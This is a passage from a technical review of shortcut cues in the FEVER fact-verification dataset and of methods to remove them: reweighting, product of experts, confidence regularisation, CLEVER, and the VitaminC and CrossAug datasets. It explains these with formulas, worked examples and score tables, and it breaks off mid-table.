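A claim-only model might do well because its pretraining text contained relevant facts. BERT's included Wikipedia, so it could have learned there that Aristotle lived in Athens. To separate the effect of such facts from that of the claims' phrasing, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of an older network, InferSent. One started with word representations learned from a large body of text and scored 57.3%. The other started with random ones, so it had no information about the world before training on FEVER, and it still scored 54.1%.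 Most of the advantage over guessing therefore comes from FEVER's own training claims.

The networks in these experiments are long out of date, and the training methods below appeared between 2019 and 2023, so their scores are of historical interest. The problem they address has outlasted them because the cues are in the data.

### The phrases that give the label away

A phrase is a useful cue if it is common and usually goes with one label. Schuster and colleagues looked for such phrases with local mutual information (LMI). For a phrase *w*, here a pair of words, and a label *l*:

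$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The first factor, *p(w,l)*, is the number of times the phrase appears in claims with this label, divided by the total number of word pairs in the training claims. The fraction is the label's frequency among claims with the phrase, *p(l|w)*, divided by its overall frequency, *p(l)*. If the phrase is unrelated to the label, the fraction is 1, so its logarithm and the LMI are both 0.

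Take "did not" and REFUTED. About 20.5% of training claims are REFUTED (29,775 of 145,449), but the figure is 83% among those with "did not". The fraction is therefore about 0.83/0.205 ≈ 4.05, and its natural logarithm is 1.40. The published LMI is 0.001478, which implies that *p(w,l)* is about 0.00106. In other words, roughly one in 950 word pairs in the training claims is a "did not" in a refuted claim:

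$$\text{LMI}(\text{did not},\text{REFUTED}) \approx 0.00106 \times 1.40 \approx 0.00148$$

Ranking phrases by *p(l|w)* alone would put rare ones at the top of the list. A phrase that occurs once, in a refuted claim, has a *p(l|w)* of 100%. If there were a million word pairs in the training claims, its LMI would be about 0.0000016, nearly a thousand times lower than that of "did not". Ranking by frequency alone would not separate "yet to" from "to be". By the same arithmetic, the two occur about equally often in refuted claims, but "yet to" has the higher LMI because it is rarer in other claims.

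| Phrase | Label | LMI × 1,000,000 | Share with this label, training | Share with this label, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | REFUTED | 1478 | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | REFUTED | 721 | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | REFUTED | 638 | 87% | 97% |
| to be | REFUTED | 438 | 50% | 65% |
| at least | SUPPORTED | 256 | 72% | 48% |
| person who | SUPPORTED | 162 | 90% | 61% |
| worked with | NOT ENOUGH INFO | 221 | 40% | 56% |

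Most of the cues for REFUTED are negations, which fits the annotators' habit of adding "not". The same cues appear in the development claims, so learning them raises a model's score. Schuster and colleagues estimate that such phrases could reveal the label of about 34% of refuted claims in the development set, 33% of supported claims and 16% of those labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO.

The cue is also easy to exploit. *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Shadowhunters did not begin its second season in March 2016". According to the evidence, the series was renewed in March 2016 and the season started in January 2017, so the claim is SUPPORTED. A model that has learned to connect "did not" with REFUTED is likely to mislabel it. An attacker who knows this could make true claims look false to such a model by wording them negatively.

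### How to build a symmetric item

Schuster and colleagues built a test set in which claim wording cannot help. They started with an ordinary FEVER pair, such as the claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" and evidence that he played point guard for the team for 13 seasons. The label is REFUTED. They then wrote a second claim that this evidence supports, "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers", and a second piece of evidence that refutes the new claim and supports the old one, "He played for the Giants and no other team". Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four test items:

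| | Evidence: 13 seasons with the Lakers | Evidence: the Giants and no other team |
|---|---|---|
| "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" | REFUTED (original pair) | SUPPORTED |
| "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" | SUPPORTED | REFUTED |

Each claim appears once with each label, so a model that receives only the claim gives the same answer both times and gets at most one right. The same applies to a model that receives only the evidence. Memorized facts don't help either, since half of the evidence describes a world in which Johnson never joined the Lakers.

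The full set has 956 pairs, made from 239 originals. Two people checked 285 pairs and agreed with the assigned labels in 94% of cases. A few labels count weak evidence as support. In the paper's main illustration, a man's membership of a Los Angeles street gang counts as support for the claim that he moved from Cuba to California at 15, although the evidence as printed doesn't mention Cuba or his age.

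The design rules out one kind of shortcut, but not all. Another item has two claims, that Tim Roth is an English actor and that he is an American actor, and two pieces of evidence that use the same adjectives. A program that checks only whether the claim's adjective appears in the evidence would get all four pairings right.

Scores on this set also depend on which version researchers use. Xu and colleagues count 717 pairs in theirs, 379 SUPPORTED and 338 REFUTED, which are the numbers left when the 239 original pairs are removed from the 956. Without those pairs, each original claim appears only once, with new evidence that reverses its label. A claim-only model that knew the FEVER label of every original claim would get all 239 of these items wrong and half of the other 478 right, for a score of 33%. A model that always gave the opposite answer would score 67%, the best possible without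 evidence.

### How far ordinary models fall

Schuster and colleagues tested three models on the generated pairs after ordinary FEVER training. Both columns of scores cover only SUPPORTED and REFUTED items.

| Model | FEVER development | Generated pairs | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | 23.1 |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 24.9 |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 27.9 |

BERT is 4.4 points ahead of NSMN on FEVER but 0.4 points behind it on the generated pairs, so its extra accuracy on ordinary claims did not help there. Three models are too few for a ranking. With about 700 items, each score has a margin of error of around ±3.6 points, so the differences in the third column may all be noise, but the drops are far too large to be explained this way.

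The drops may be bigger because Schuster and colleagues chose only original pairs that NSMN had judged correctly. Claims in such pairs are more likely than average to contain a helpful cue, which becomes misleading once the new evidence reverses the label. However, if these scores come from the 717-pair version, a model that relied only on cues would score well below 50%. BERT's 58% would then suggest that it used the evidence a good deal, though often not enough to outweigh the claim's wording.

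### Four methods for removing the shortcut

Writing a symmetric training set by hand would have been too expensive, so researchers looked for ways to train models on FEVER without teaching them its cues. All four methods below estimate how much the claim alone reveals about the verdict. They differ in where they use that estimate, from the weighting of training examples to the final verdict.

**Reweighting.** Schuster and colleagues give each training example *i* an extra weight *α*, which is never negative. For every phrase *w* and label *c*, they calculate the weighted share of claims containing the phrase that have that label:

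$$b_w^c = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[w \in x_i]\,(1+\alpha_i)\,\mathbb{1}[y_i = c]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[w \in x_i]\,(1+\alpha_i)}$$

They choose the weights that make the largest share for each phrase as small as possible, with a penalty *λ* on large weights, and then train the verifier with a weighted version of its usual loss *L*:

$$\min_{\alpha}\left(\sum_w \max_c b_w^c + \lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2\right) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1+\alpha_i)\,L(x_i, y_i)$$

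Reweighting reduced the share of REFUTED among claims containing "did not" from 83% to 35%. For this phrase alone, counting each refuted claim once and every other claim about nine times would have the same effect. The method handles only cues that are short phrases.

**Product of experts.** Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train a claim-only model alongside the main one. Let *q(k)* be the probability that the claim-only model gives label *k* and *p(k)* the probability from the main model. During training, the loss depends on the product of the two:

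$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PoE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{q_i(y_i)\,p_i(y_i)}{\sum_k q_i(k)\,p_i(k)}$$

Suppose the main model gives each of the three labels a probability of one third, while the claim-only model gives REFUTED 90% and the other labels 5% each because the claim contains "did not". If the correct label is REFUTED, the combined probability of that label is already 90%. The loss is 0.11, compared with 1.10 in ordinary training, so the main model learns little from the example. If the correct label is SUPPORTED, its combined probability is 5% and the loss is 3.0, so training pushes the main model strongly to use the evidence. After training, the developers discard the claim-only model.

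The same paper proposes a variant called debiased focal loss, which reduces the weight of easy examples directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFL}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-q_i(y_i)\right)^{\gamma}\log p_i(y_i)$$

The researchers used *γ* = 2, so an example that the claim-only model gets right with 90% confidence has one hundredth of its normal weight.

**Confidence regularisation.** Both of these losses largely ignore examples with strong cues, even though such examples also contain evidence to learn from. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, keep them and lower the confidence they ask for. They first train an ordinary verifier, the teacher, whose probabilities are *t(k)*. They set *β* to the probability that a claim-only model gives the correct label and use it to flatten the teacher's answer. A second network of the same design then learns to reproduce the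 flattened probabilities:

$$s_i(k) = \frac{t_i(k)^{1-\beta_i}}{\sum_j t_i(j)^{1-\beta_i}} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CR}} = -\sum_i\sum_k s_i(k)\,\log p_i(k)$$

Suppose the teacher assigns the three labels probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. If the verdict is hard to guess from the claim alone (*β* = 0.1), the second network's target for the top label is still about 87%. If it is easy to guess (*β* = 0.8), the target falls to 47%, with 26% for each of the other labels. The top label is still the same, so the network learns the right verdict but is trained to rely less on the cue in the claim.

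**Counterfactual correction.** Xu and colleagues leave training almost unchanged and correct the verdict afterwards. Their system, CLEVER, consists of a model that receives claim and evidence and a separate model that receives the claim alone. The developers train both with the usual cross-entropy loss (CE), and the system then subtracts one output *O* from the other:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(O_{\text{claim}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(O_{\text{claim+evidence}}) \qquad\qquad O_{\text{final}} = O_{\text{claim+evidence}} - O_{\text{claim}}$$

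In one example, the claim and the evidence both list states that allow the electric chair, but one list has Idaho where the other has Virginia. The correct label is REFUTED. The claim-only model gives SUPPORTED 98%, and the full model gives it 89%. Subtracting the claim-only scores from the full model's scores leaves −9 points for SUPPORTED and +9 for REFUTED, so the final verdict is REFUTED, even though both models scored SUPPORTED higher.

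With two labels, this rule means that the verdict depends on whether the evidence raised or lowered the probability, however slightly. That can go wrong. If the claim-only model gave a true claim 98% and the full model gave it 97%, CLEVER would reject the claim even though both models were right and almost certain. (Xu and colleagues mention a coefficient that controls the strength of the subtraction, but their worked examples match a plain subtraction.)

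### The scores side by side

All scores in the table come from the four papers and are for BERT models. "Symmetric" is the first version of the set, and "Symmetric 2" is a revised version that Utama and colleagues also used. The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs.

| Tested by | Method | FEVER | Symmetric | Symmetric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Ordinary training | 86.2 | 58.3 | – |
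| | Reweighting | 84.6 | 61.6 | – |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary training | 85.99 | 56.49 | – |
| | Product of experts | 86.46 | 66.25 | – |
| | Debiased focal loss | 83.07 | 64.02 | – |
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary training | 85.8 ± 0.1 | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 64.4 ± 0.6 |
| | Reweighting | 85.5 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.1 | 66.5 ± 1.3 |
| | Product of experts | 83.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.5 | 65.5 ± 0.7 |
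| | Confidence regularisation | 86.4 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.4 | 66.2 ± 0.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, two labels only | Ordinary training | – | 72.08 ± 0.51 | – |
| | Reweighting | – | 73.39 ± 0.71 | – |
| | Product of experts | – | 76.43 ± 0.64 | – |
| | CLEVER | – | 84.73 ± 0.69 | – |

Every method raises the symmetric score, but in the first three studies none brings it close to ordinary FEVER accuracy. Reweighting lowers BERT's FEVER accuracy by 1.6 points in the original paper and by 0.3 in the repeat by Utama and colleagues. For the older ESIM network, the original paper reports that reweighting lowers FEVER accuracy by 4.8 points and raises accuracy on the generated pairs by 3.4. Debiased focal loss lowers BERT's FEVER accuracy by about 3 points.

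Reported results for product of experts vary. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report a gain of almost 10 points on the symmetric set and a slight gain on FEVER. Utama and colleagues found a symmetric gain of only 3.8 points, and FEVER accuracy fell by 2.5. They trained the claim-only model before the main one, not together with it, which may explain part of the difference. Results also depend on the model used to capture bias. *Guide the Learner* (2023), which refines the same method, reports substantially better symmetric scores when that model receives only claims than when it is a small general-purpose network. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also report no repeated runs for their 10-point gain, so it's hard to know how much of it was luck.

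Utama and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the main model getting almost no signal from examples with strong cues, which leaves it fewer examples to learn the task from. They examined a product-of-experts model trained on a different task, natural language inference, and found that most of its new errors on ordinary test items were on examples with strong cues. Adding the biased model back at prediction time restored the accuracy but removed the gain in robustness.

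Their own method is the clearest case of both scores rising, by 0.6 points on FEVER and 2.6 on the symmetric set, which is a modest amount of transfer. In their language inference tests, copying a teacher whose predictions had not been flattened produced some of the improvement, so not all of it comes from treating the cue specially.

CLEVER has by far the highest symmetric score, but it started from a much higher baseline. Xu and colleagues removed all NOT ENOUGH INFO claims from training because the test sets contain none, and ordinary BERT then scored 72.08%. That is about 14 points above the baselines in the other papers, which is more than any debiasing method achieved. The likely reason is simple: a model with three labels can waste answers on one that is never correct here. Against its own baseline, CLEVER gained 12.65 points. (The paper gives this as 17.55%, a percentage of the baseline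 score.)

Xu and colleagues don't report CLEVER's accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims, where one would expect the subtraction to do the most harm. Of the 16,664 two-label development items, their "Hard" set contains 3,317 that a claim-only model gets wrong. If those are all the items it gets wrong, the claim-only model is right on the other 80%, and for those claims the subtraction works against a correct cue.

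### How much weight the symmetric scores can bear

None of these studies describes choosing its settings by their score on the symmetric test set. Schuster and colleagues kept the set for testing because it was so small, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues fixed *γ* at 2 throughout. Utama and colleagues point out that confidence regularisation has no settings of this kind to choose. They left a rival method's settings at their defaults because they had no separate data for tuning, which may have put that method at a disadvantage. The more likely problem is that, with one small public test and no development set, a series of papers can gradually come to favour whatever happens to work on those few hundred items.

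Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the gains, at least in the study that measured it best. Utama and colleagues averaged each symmetric score over five runs, and the standard deviation was between 0.4 and 1.5 points for the methods in the table. The methods improved on ordinary BERT by more than that, 2.6 to 3.8 points. The differences among the methods are less certain, and their order changes on the revised set, where product of experts falls to last place with a gain of 1.1 points.

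However, repeating the runs does not make up for the small number of items. The items also come in related groups, each built from one original, so 717 pairs contain less information than 717 independent claims. A difference of a point or two between methods could come from the choice of originals.

CLEVER's worked examples show that it uses evidence, but its test scores don't measure how much of its gain comes from using evidence better. On the 717-pair version, a system can gain by predicting the opposite of what the claim's cues suggest, and CLEVER's subtraction pushes the verdict in that direction. The effect is stronger on the Hard set, where CLEVER scored 90.17%. That set has only two labels, so a program that always contradicted the claim-only model used to select the items would score 100% without reading any evidence. A program that always answered REFUTED would score 79.5%, slightly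 above ordinary BERT's 78.05%.

### Other manipulations

A verifier that no longer relies on giveaway phrases might still fail when a claim is changed in some other way. Xu and colleagues tested this on 766 manipulated FEVER claims from Thorne and colleagues. Ordinary BERT scored 61.93%, reweighting 64.52%, product of experts 67.21% and CLEVER 68.34%. Some of the benefit carries over, though CLEVER's gain of 6.4 points is about half its gain on the symmetric set. The paper doesn't break the scores down by type of manipulation. Many of the rules that Thorne and colleagues wrote add a negation, so part of the improvement may come from relying less on the same shortcut.

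Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got a clearer answer from natural language inference, where they could test two shortcuts separately. Models trained for this task learn to connect negation words with contradiction, much as FEVER models do. They also tend to predict that one sentence follows from another if the two share most of their words. The HANS test set exposes this second shortcut with pairs like "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

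Training with product of experts to counter the wording cues improved accuracy by 1.7 points on items where those cues mislead. Accuracy on HANS went from 61.88% to 60.43%, a smaller change than the baseline showed between runs. When the researchers added a second biased model for word overlap, accuracy on HANS rose to 68.04%, while the gain on the items with misleading cues shrank to 1.1 points. Removing one shortcut did not remove the other, and the developers had to know about both in advance.

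The same study found a weaker but broader benefit. Models debiased on one inference dataset did better than ordinary ones on 10 of 12 others, by 0.2 to 3.8 points depending on the dataset and the method. For these tests, the researchers tuned the strength of the correction on development data from each target dataset, which a developer facing an unknown attacker can't do.

Debiasing may also stop a model from acting on a cue without removing the cue from its internal representations. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) examined models trained with product of experts, debiased focal loss and confidence regularisation, and found that bias became more accessible in their representations. This gives some reason to worry that later training could bring the old behaviour back, although that is a separate question.

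Researchers continued to work on the trade-off for a few years. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) replaced the single biased model with one for each label and reported 85.6% on FEVER and 68.1% on the symmetric set. Other research changed the training data. For example, VitaminC added evidence that differs in one fact, and CrossAug added rewritten claims.

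### Claim-only models on newer datasets

Recent studies have returned to claim-only models, mostly to check whether newer datasets have the same weakness. Usmanova and colleagues trained several on four datasets and found that how they compared with systems that use evidence depended on the dataset. Those systems included Meta's Llama 3.1 models and the top two entries in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition.

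On ClimateCheck, a set of social media claims about climate, a claim-only Longformer model was right 61.8% of the time and beat every system that used evidence. Even a simple statistical classifier based on the words in the claim did better than the two competition entries. On SciFact, where experts wrote claims about biomedical research, every fine-tuned claim-only model stayed below 47%, while the better of the two competition entries reached 70.2%. The ClimateCheck result reflects weak retrieval as well as cues in the claims. The systems had to search almost 400,000 scientific abstracts and often found poor evidence, and the Llama models were less accurate with the retrieved text than with the claim alone.

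*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tested another system built on Llama 3.1 without evidence and found that it tended to give cautious verdicts. Dataset builders have also started to check for cues before release. *VeriTaS* (2026) includes corrected versions of some claims. Their style might make them recognisable, but the paper's analysis found no strong evidence that models could exploit this.

FEVER's cues still affect new experiments. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) kept each FEVER claim fixed and swapped its evidence, much as the symmetric set does, to see whether the verdict changed. A classifier with access to the model's internal representation of the claim reached about 84% accuracy, but its verdicts tended to stay the same after the swap. A classifier that could use only the representation of the evidence was less accurate on ordinary items but better indicated whether the model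 had used the evidence.

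## Training on evidence that differs by one fact: VitaminC

The debiasing methods kept FEVER's training claims and were designed to reduce models' reliance on their phrasing. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) instead built a new dataset, VitaminC, presented in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. It extends the idea behind the symmetric FEVER set from a few hundred test items to several hundred thousand items, most of them for training.

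Most of the items come from Wikipedia's edit history. When an editor updates a box-office total or corrects a date, the old and new versions of the sentence are nearly identical except for that fact. VitaminC uses both versions as evidence for judging the same claim. If one version supports the claim and the other refutes it, the two items form a contrastive pair.

### From a Wikipedia edit to four items

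Many Wikipedia edits only fix spelling or style, so Schuster and colleagues used a BERT classifier to find edits that probably changed a fact, and annotators then checked them. This left over 100,000 factual revisions. Where possible, annotators wrote two claims for each revision, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports.

Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, quote part of a VitaminC claim, "grossed more than $25 million", which they tested against evidence that gives the figure as $24.9 million. The rest of this example is invented:

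| | Old sentence: "The film has grossed $24.9 million" | New sentence: "The film has grossed $25.6 million" |
|---|---|---|
| "The film grossed more than $25 million" | REFUTED | SUPPORTED |
| "The film grossed less than $25 million" | SUPPORTED | REFUTED |

Each row is a contrastive pair in which only the evidence changes. In each column only the claim changes, as it does when someone manipulates a claim. Training on all four items therefore exposes a model to both kinds of change, although VitaminC is best known for the changes in evidence.

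Some edits add a fact without replacing an old one, and these produce one claim and two items. If the old sentence had given no box-office figure, for example, the new sentence would still support the first claim, but the old one would neither support nor refute it, so the second label would be NOT ENOUGH INFO.

VitaminC has 488,904 items, of which 325,724 are based on real Wikipedia revisions, about three per revision. The other 163,180 are synthetic. Real revisions mostly concern facts that change often, especially numbers, so Schuster and colleagues added the synthetic items, based on FEVER, to cover other subjects. Annotators wrote them in much the same way as those in the symmetric set.

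### Why cues in the claim stop paying off

As on the symmetric set, a model that ignores the evidence gives the same answer to both items in a row of the table. Let *p* be the probability it gives to SUPPORTED. Because one item is SUPPORTED and the other REFUTED, its average training loss over the pair is:

$$L(p) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln p + \ln(1-p)\right]$$

The loss is lowest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Any lean towards one label makes it worse.

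In FEVER, 83% of the training claims containing "did not" are REFUTED. If the other 17% were all SUPPORTED, a model that answered REFUTED with 83% confidence would have an average loss of 0.46 on these claims, well below the 0.69 of a model that gave each label 50%. On a VitaminC contrastive pair, where one piece of evidence supports the claim and the other refutes it, the same answer gives an average loss of 0.98. Training on such pairs therefore pushes the model to stop relying on the phrase alone, because it can get below 0.69 only by using the evidence.

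Word overlap also becomes less useful for predicting the label. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) reports that in FEVER, the overlap between claim and evidence is 69% for SUPPORTED claims, 59% for REFUTED and 54% for NOT ENOUGH INFO. In VitaminC, the two evidence sentences in a pair are nearly identical, so both overlap with the claim to about the same extent. A model could still look for the claim's exact number in the evidence, so Schuster and colleagues asked annotators to avoid copying phrases and values where possible. For example, neither evidence sentence for the claim about $25 million contains that figure, so the model has to work out which amount is larger.

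The argument applies fully only to claims that have both supporting and refuting evidence. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test with 2,000 VitaminC claims. Verdict accuracy was measured on only 804 of them, because contrastive claims have no single correct verdict and were left out. Those 804 evidently lean towards SUPPORTED, since a method that never answers "refute" scores well on them. A model may therefore still learn cues from VitaminC, such as the kind of claim annotators write when an edit only adds information.

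### The gains reported in 2021

Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on different combinations of training data and tested the resulting models on adversarial data. The fact verification tests included claims from the FEVER 2.0 contest, the symmetric set, and claims built around trigger words that tend to cause errors. Training on VitaminC improved accuracy by 10% on adversarial fact verification and by 6% on adversarial natural language inference.

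The 10% figure combines results on different problems, and we have little reason to expect equal progress on all of them. The symmetric set tests whether a model changes its verdict when the evidence changes, which is what VitaminC trains it to do. Many FEVER 2.0 claims require facts from two Wikipedia pages, and VitaminC cannot teach a model to combine pages because each item has only one evidence sentence. VitaminC also offers little practice with edits that leave the verdict unchanged, because its pairs focus on edits that alter it.

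### What could have caused the gain

The amount of data is one possible cause. VitaminC has 370,653 training items, about two and a half times as many as FEVER, so adding it to FEVER more than triples the training set. This might help even if the new items had no special structure.

Schuster and colleagues tested this by fixing the training set at 100,000 SUPPORTED and REFUTED items and varying how many came from VitaminC and how many from FEVER. Accuracy on the adversarial tests rose with VitaminC's share, so extra data cannot explain the whole gain. VitaminC's items must be more useful for these tests than FEVER's.

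The pairing may not explain VitaminC's benefit, because VitaminC also differs from FEVER in its subjects, its many numerical claims and its lower word overlap between claim and evidence. To isolate the effect of pairing, one could train one model on 50,000 complete pairs and another on 100,000 items that each come from a different revision. The two training sets would have the same amount and kind of text, but only the first would contain the same claim with opposite labels. The 2021 paper does not include this test. Even the second model might benefit, because breaking up the pairs at random would leave phrases such as "did not" about equally common under both labels. The comparison would show whether a model needs both halves of a pair or only needs data in which the wording of a claim does not strongly predict its label.

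The synthetic third of VitaminC closely resembles the symmetric set, so some of the gain on that set comes from training on similar items. The smaller gain on adversarial inference is better evidence of a general benefit, because those items come from a related task and people wrote them to mislead models in other ways.

### The cost on FEVER and other datasets

Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, measured how well a model trained on one dataset performs on another. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an improved version of BERT with 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and supplied the evidence directly. They tested on ordinary items from each dataset, so their results show how training on VitaminC affects accuracy on other datasets but do not measure resistance to attacks.

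With all three labels, the model trained on VitaminC had a macro-F1 score of 65.32 on FEVER, compared with 89.28 for a model trained on FEVER. The gap was similar on VitaminC, where the FEVER model scored 62.11 and a model trained on VitaminC scored 86.76.

Most of the drop in score on FEVER seems to come from the NOT ENOUGH INFO label. When Pan and colleagues used only the other two labels, the VitaminC model scored 94.46 on FEVER, compared with 94.91 for a model trained on FEVER's own claims with whole paragraphs as evidence. NOT ENOUGH INFO means something different in each dataset. In VitaminC, the evidence is often an earlier version of the right sentence with one fact missing. For FEVER's claims with this label, Pan and colleagues used sentences from a search system, which may have little to do with the claim. A developer who needs the third label should therefore keep FEVER in the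 training data.

The close match on two labels is less impressive than it looks, because VitaminC's synthetic items come from FEVER. The other datasets give a more independent comparison. These are the two-label F1 scores:

| Test set | Trained on FEVER | Trained on VitaminC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Fact | 63.99 | 70.32 | +6.33 |
| FAVIQ | 61.64 | 62.98 | +1.34 |
| Fool Me Twice | 84.02 | 84.57 | +0.55 |
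| PubHealth | 58.25 | 55.32 | −2.93 |
| SciFact | 87.37 | 69.31 | −18.06 |
| Climate-FEVER | 80.21 | 54.59 | −25.62 |

The FEVER model in this table used sentence-level evidence, as did the SciFact and Climate-FEVER tests. VitaminC's clearest advantage is on COVID-Fact, a set of claims about the pandemic. The false claims in COVID-Fact are true ones with important words replaced, so it is one of the closest tests here to manipulated claims. The advantage could come from training on small factual differences, but VitaminC also contains revisions to pages about COVID-19. On Fool Me Twice, a set of claims that players wrote to deceive each other in a game, the two training sets give nearly the same results.

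Models trained on VitaminC did much worse on scientific and climate claims than models trained on FEVER. The two-label scores may exaggerate the gap, since it shrinks to 5.60 points on SciFact and 4.30 on Climate-FEVER when the tests include NOT ENOUGH INFO. One possible reason for the gap is that VitaminC evidence closely matches its claim in wording and detail, while evidence for a real climate claim may address it only loosely. Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

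They did try to control for the amount of data by training on only 800 items from each dataset. At that size, VitaminC and FEVER look almost equally good:

| Test set | 800 FEVER items | 800 VitaminC items | Always SUPPORTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealth | 24.57 | 24.98 | 25.0 |
| SciFact | 19.64 | 20.04 | 20.0 |
| Climate-FEVER | 13.66 | 13.78 | 13.3 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, shows what a program would score if it answered SUPPORTED to every claim. If a share *s* of the claims is SUPPORTED, the program's F1 for that label is 2*s*/(1+*s*), and its F1 for the other two is zero. Its macro-F1 is therefore:

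$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2s}{1+s}$$

On PubHealth, where 60% of claims are SUPPORTED, this gives 0.25, or 25.0 on the scale in the table. The trained models score almost exactly the same as this program on all three datasets, so they probably learned to give one answer to nearly every claim. The test is too small to show whether an item from VitaminC teaches more than an item from FEVER. The 100,000-item comparison from 2021 is much better evidence on that.

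### VitaminC and current models

Researchers still use VitaminC, though often for other purposes. *TRUE* (2022) includes it in a collection of tests for factual consistency, or whether a text agrees with its source. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses it to test methods meant to return evidence on both sides of a claim. FEVER is less suitable for this because its claims typically have evidence on only one side.

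In *R2VC*, Dixit and Pandey (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on VitaminC and placed the model in a larger pipeline. The pipeline searches Wikipedia, generates 16 candidate answers, chooses among them with a separate inference model and answers "uncertain" when its confidence is low. They also tested the pipeline with Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from Alibaba.

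| Model | FEVER, original model | FEVER, full pipeline | VitaminC, original model | VitaminC, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B | 74.54% | 84.71% | 87.81% | 99.78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.53% | 83.44% | 88.76% | 99.21% |

Dixit and Pandey fine-tuned on all parts of VitaminC, including the test items, so the near-perfect scores on that dataset are not evidence of better verification. The FEVER scores are more useful, but only part of the improvement came from the training data. When they kept the fine-tuned model but removed the step that chooses among candidates, the Nemotron system's accuracy on FEVER fell to 76.24%, only 1.70 points above the original model. This suggests that fine-tuning alone did little for FEVER accuracy, though it doesn't measure the effect of VitaminC exactly, because the parts of a pipeline can depend on one another.

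Dixit and Pandey's training data may also have lacked the NOT ENOUGH INFO label. They count 317,672 training items, 52,981 fewer than Pan and colleagues. The missing items make up 14% of the full training set, close to the 15% that Pan and colleagues report for NOT ENOUGH INFO. If the version that Dixit and Pandey used contained only SUPPORTED and REFUTED items, the model had no training examples of that label, and the pipeline's confidence threshold had to make up for this on FEVER.

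Models' scores before training on VitaminC better indicate whether the dataset is still needed. Qwen3-8B reached 88.76% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 88.84 on VitaminC before Dixit and Pandey trained it on the dataset. The FEVER-trained RoBERTa model scored 79.79 on VitaminC's two-label items. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different test items and labels, but a small general-purpose model now seems to handle many one-fact differences that an older FEVER verifier missed. Such a model leaves less room for improvement through contrastive training than ALBERT did.

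Training on VitaminC can still improve performance on the same kind of item. After Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B on VitaminC, its accuracy on numerical revisions rose from 90.96% to 98.05%, but it scored only 80.86% on a test made up mostly of QuanTemp claims with altered numbers.

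## Training on rewritten and purpose-written claims: CrossAug, Fool Me Twice and AdvERSEM

Datasets like VitaminC are slow and expensive to build because annotators write the claims. CrossAug avoids most of this time and expense by automatically generating contrastive pairs from claims already in FEVER. AdvERSEM also edits existing claims automatically, but it makes specific changes to their meaning, such as adding a hedge. Fool Me Twice relies on people, who write new claims in a game that rewards difficult ones. All three give developers harder claims to train on, but the benefit depends heavily on how closely the test claims resemble the new training claims.

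### CrossAug: a negative claim and an edited sentence

*CrossAug* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2021) starts with a SUPPORTED claim from FEVER and its evidence. BART, a language model that converts one text into another, writes a negative version of the claim. BART learned to do this from WikiFactCheck-English, a dataset in which people wrote a false counterpart to each true claim.

A program then compares the two claims, finds the words that changed and makes the same substitution in the evidence. In the paper's example, the claim is that *Little Miss Sunshine* was filmed over 30 days, and BART changes this to "less than 10 days". In the edited evidence, filming "took place less than 10 days in Arizona", which is clumsy but supports the new claim and refutes the old one. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives one original item and three new ones, and all four enter training:

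| | Original evidence: over 30 days | Edited evidence: less than 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| "Filmed over 30 days" | SUPPORTED (original pair) | REFUTED |
| "Filmed less than 10 days" | REFUTED | SUPPORTED |

This is the same layout as the symmetric FEVER set, but produced without annotators. If more than three words changed, the program adds only the new claim with the original evidence, because long substitutions in the evidence often produced nonsense. The published figures imply a training set of about 243,000 FEVER items and 141,000 generated ones. Lee and colleagues report no human check of the generated labels.

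The CrossAug paper compares BERT models fine-tuned with CrossAug and with several alternatives. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. "Manipulated claims" are from Thorne and Vlachos's adversarial set.

| Training | FEVER | Symmetric | Manipulated claims | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.15 | 58.77 | 49.66 | 40.81 |
| With random word edits | 85.09 | 58.55 | 51.41 | 41.21 |
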